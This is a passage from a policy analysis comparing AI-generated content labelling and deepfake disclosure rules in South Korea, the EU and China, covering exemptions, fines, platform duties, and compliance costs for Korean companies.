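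The European definition of a deepfake is close to the Korean one. The AI Act refers to content that resembles "existing" people, places or events, but the guidelines extend this to anything that could plausibly exist. The main difference is that the European test also considers what the audience expects. A scene with real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie is not a deepfake, because filmgoers expect artificial scenery, but a digitally de-aged actor is. A film producer who uses de-ageing software in Europe therefore has to disclose it, although for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works the disclosure need not spoil the film. A Korean producer has no duty to disclose it.

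### What Article 50 leaves out

Under the European text, providers don't have to mark standard edits, or changes that don't substantially alter the original or its meaning. The guidelines list blurred faces, noise removal and transcripts as examples, so the photographer and the journalist in BSA's comments would both be exempt. Like Kim's bill, the European text joins its two conditions with "or". The guidelines limit the effect of this by excluding the generation of new content from standard editing, so an image in which AI has placed a politician in front of a burning building would still need a mark.

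Source code is exempt too, whereas the Korean guidelines suggest marking it in a comment. Games have a narrower exemption for output that players see live and nobody records or passes on, if marking is not feasible and players know AI is involved. This exemption would not clearly cover the screenshots and clips that worry Korean game companies.

Public-interest text needs no label if a person has checked its substance, not just its spelling, and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. There are also exceptions for AI that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime.

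The EU's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined up to €60,000, and a company with a turnover of €100 billion up to €3 billion. South Korea's maximum is 30 million won for both.

### The code of practice

A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary code, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. Providers that sign it agree to use several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). If a platform strips the metadata, a second kind of mark may survive.

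Signing the code mainly reduces legal uncertainty. Authorities will check whether signatories follow the code, while other companies must show that their own methods are adequate and should expect more requests for information. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories by 18 November, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Neither xAI nor Naver had signed the section for providers.

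### Extra time for existing systems

The EU gave generative systems already on the market only four more months to comply with the marking duty. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, gave providers of systems launched before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026. It took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Newer systems got no extra time, and neither did deployers, who have had to label deepfakes since August.

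This is the kind of delay that BSA wanted from South Korea, because it postponed the duty itself and not just the fines.

European enforcement has barely begun. Poland's AI authority started work on 28 October, the first national one in the EU to do so, according to 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026).

The Omnibus also amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, a harm that labels can't prevent. The ban has applied since 2 December. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The AI Basic Act has no equivalent ban.

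### China's Measures and national standard

China places duties on almost everyone who handles AI-made content. Four agencies, including the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content on 7 March 2025, according to the official notice. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on the same day as the Measures. It specifies the format, position, colour and clarity of visible labels, and how to embed hidden ones in a file.

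The Measures call visible labels "explicit" and machine-readable marks "implicit". Explicit labels are compulsory for services that fall under an earlier regulation on "deep synthesis", which covers output likely to confuse or mislead the public. A video must carry a label at the start, but labels in the middle and at the end are optional, so a clip cut from the middle may have no visible label. The Korean rule for deepfakes is stricter and requires the label to stay for as long as the AI-made footage runs.

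The implicit label is also compulsory and goes in the file's metadata. It states that the content is synthetic and gives the name or code of the service that made it, along with a reference number for the content. The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

In China, a company that supplies a model to other companies' apps may also have these duties. The Chinese standard's definition of a generation service includes services offered to the public through programming interfaces, according to Geopolitechs' translation, *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*. It is less clear whether Korean developers in the same position have these duties.

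Platforms have to check what people upload. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an English text in a database of AI laws, sets out three cases:

- If the metadata contains an implicit label, the platform must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated.
- If it does not, but the person posting says that AI made the content, the platform must say that it may be AI-generated.
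- If there is neither a mark nor a declaration, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, it must say that it suspects the content is AI-generated.

In each case the platform also adds its own name or code and a reference number to the metadata, which creates a record of the platforms the file has passed through. App stores must ask developers whether their apps offer generative AI and check the developers' labelling materials.

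China's Measures contain two rules that the AI Basic Act lacks. People who post AI-made content must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool, and no one may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or provide tools for doing so.

A user can still ask a service for a file without a visible label. The service may supply one if its user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling, and it must keep logs for at least six months. The Measures set no fines of their own. Regulators punish violations under other laws, so the severity of the rules depends heavily on how officials use those laws.

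### The three systems compared

| | South Korea | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | AI developers and service operators | Providers and deployers | Generation services, platforms, app stores and people who post |
| Visible label | The company behind the tool labels deepfakes; for other output it can choose a hidden mark | The deployer labels deepfakes and some public-interest text | The generation service labels output that could mislead; the platform adds its own label |
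| Machine-readable mark | Optional, and needs at least one accompanying notice | Compulsory, with a means of detection | Compulsory in metadata; watermarks encouraged |
| Platform's duty | None in the AI Basic Act | None in the AI Act; very large platforms must reduce risks under the Digital Services Act | Check files, classify them and label them |
| Poster's duty | None in the AI Basic Act | Label deepfakes, unless the use is purely personal | Declare and label AI-made content |
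| Exceptions | Obvious AI use and internal use; lighter rule for creative works | Minor editing, crime-fighting and reviewed text; lighter rule for creative works and satire | Files without a visible label on request, with logs |
| Sanctions | Up to 30 million won | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; the lower figure for smaller companies | Penalties under other laws |

### A speech that never happened

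Suppose someone uses an AI app to make a photorealistic video of a politician announcing that her party will abolish the state pension. She never said this. The video counts as a deepfake under South Korea's rules, and the European guidelines give a very similar case as an example of a deepfake.

While the video plays inside the app, the company that runs the app is responsible for disclosure in South Korea, the EU and China. In South Korea, it must tell users in advance that the app uses generative AI, and a label on the playback screen is enough for the video itself. In the EU, it must mark the video in machine-readable form. In China, it must add both a visible label and a mark in the metadata.

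The company is still responsible when the user downloads the file, but the required labels differ. Under the Korean rules, the file has a visible label throughout. Under the Chinese rules, it has a hidden mark and, unless the user has asked for a version without one, a visible label at the start. Under the European rules, it needs only the hidden mark, because the AI Act leaves visible labels to deployers.

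The three systems differ most when the user posts the video. In South Korea, nobody is responsible for the label at that point, and the user can crop out the logo before posting without breaking the AI Basic Act. Within 90 days of an election, however, the election law bans the video altogether.

In the EU, whether a deepfake video of a politician must be labelled depends on who posts it. A paid campaign consultant is a deployer and must tell viewers that the video is artificial when they first see it. A YouTuber who regularly earns money from videos also counts as a professional. A private citizen who dislikes the politician probably has no duty, because the final guidelines treat deepfakes that people make in a personal capacity and share on social media as personal use. The draft of May 2026 did not treat deepfakes that people make public as personal use, according to a summary on the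 legal news site Mondaq. The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could still adopt the stricter reading.

The platform that hosts the video is not a deployer either. The guidelines strongly encourage it to preserve marks. A very large platform must also reduce the risks that deepfakes pose to elections, and prominent labels are one of the listed measures.

In China, the poster must declare that AI made the video, and the platform must check for the hidden mark and label any video that has it. Even if the poster removes the mark and declares nothing, the platform must add a warning when it detects signs of AI.

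When a private citizen posts an AI-generated video, South Korea's lighter law can protect viewers better than the European one. Under the Korean law the video has a visible logo unless someone removes it, whereas under the European law it has no visible label unless the platform reads the hidden mark and adds one.

### Would Korean companies need two systems?

Within days of Article 50 taking effect, Jeong Won-jun, a senior research fellow at the Korean law firm Lee & Ko, described the Korean rules as flexible and focused on informing the final user, and the European rules as a double system of technical marks and notices. He warned that if Korean standards diverge too far from international ones, the rules may look light at first but leave companies paying twice for development and compliance (김, 2026, *EU, AI법 투명성 구체화…"한국, 책임 주체·면제 기준 보완 필요"*).

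The effect of these differences depends on which system a company builds first. A company that starts with the European rules already has hidden marks and a way to detect them. To comply in South Korea, it must add a visible label to exported deepfakes, give a notice with other output, and label some light edits that Europe exempts. These are mostly changes to settings and screens and should cost much less than the marking system itself.

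A start-up that begins in South Korea has a harder time. It can comply there with simple metadata, one message at download and a line in the terms of use. In Europe it would probably need stronger marks and a detection tool, and the guidelines do not accept a notice in terms of use that people often don't read. Jeong's warning applies best to this company, which would have to replace much of its first system just as it was trying to expand.

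There is still a good case for starting with a light law. Korean start-ups were struggling even with the present rules, and many may never sell in Europe. The technical standards were also unsettled, so a detailed Korean rule could have committed companies to the wrong technology. Europe's experience supports this caution. The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk AI, and its preamble says that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

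In *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*, 이 and 남 (2026) report that Choi Kyoung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, saw little immediate effect on the Korean market from enforcement of the EU AI Act. Choi thought the government might draw on the Act's detailed criteria when it amends South Korea's provisions on deepfakes and high-impact AI. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at BKL, told 김 that the most urgent change was clearer exemptions, with specific examples such as translation and grammar correction. South Korea could adopt these exemptions without copying all of Article 50 of the EU Act.

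If South Korea accepted the technical formats that Europe adopts for marking AI-generated content, a start-up could build one marking system for both markets, even if the two laws still differed on who adds the visible label. Jeong also proposed legal protection for companies that follow a recognised standard, similar to the benefit of signing the European code.

### The price of the Chinese model

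China's rules close gaps that South Korea and the EU leave open, but they require much more checking and record-keeping. The Measures don't exempt small platforms, which must read metadata and look for traces of AI just as the largest do. Detection software also makes mistakes, so a platform could label a genuine protest video as suspected AI, and the Measures provide no procedure for challenging the label. A witness trying to show what happened could be worse off with that label than with none.

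The Chinese rules also make anonymous speech riskier. The compulsory mark names the service and not the user, but its reference number could be traced to an account if the service keeps the right records. The service must keep such records for files without a visible label. According to the Chinese text reproduced by Zhejiang A&F University, these logs must include information about the recipient. Services must also share labelling information more widely to help combat crime. A satirist who mocks an official with an AI-made video would have good reason to worry, and the Measures contain no lighter rule for satire.

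The European guidelines, by contrast, say that a mark should show how the content was made, not who made it, and that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. The Korean duty is likewise only to disclose that AI made the output.

South Korea could adopt the most useful part of the Chinese system without the surveillance. Jeong proposed requiring platforms to preserve any marks and origin information that a file already has. A platform can do this without knowing who posted the file or guessing whether an unmarked video is real.
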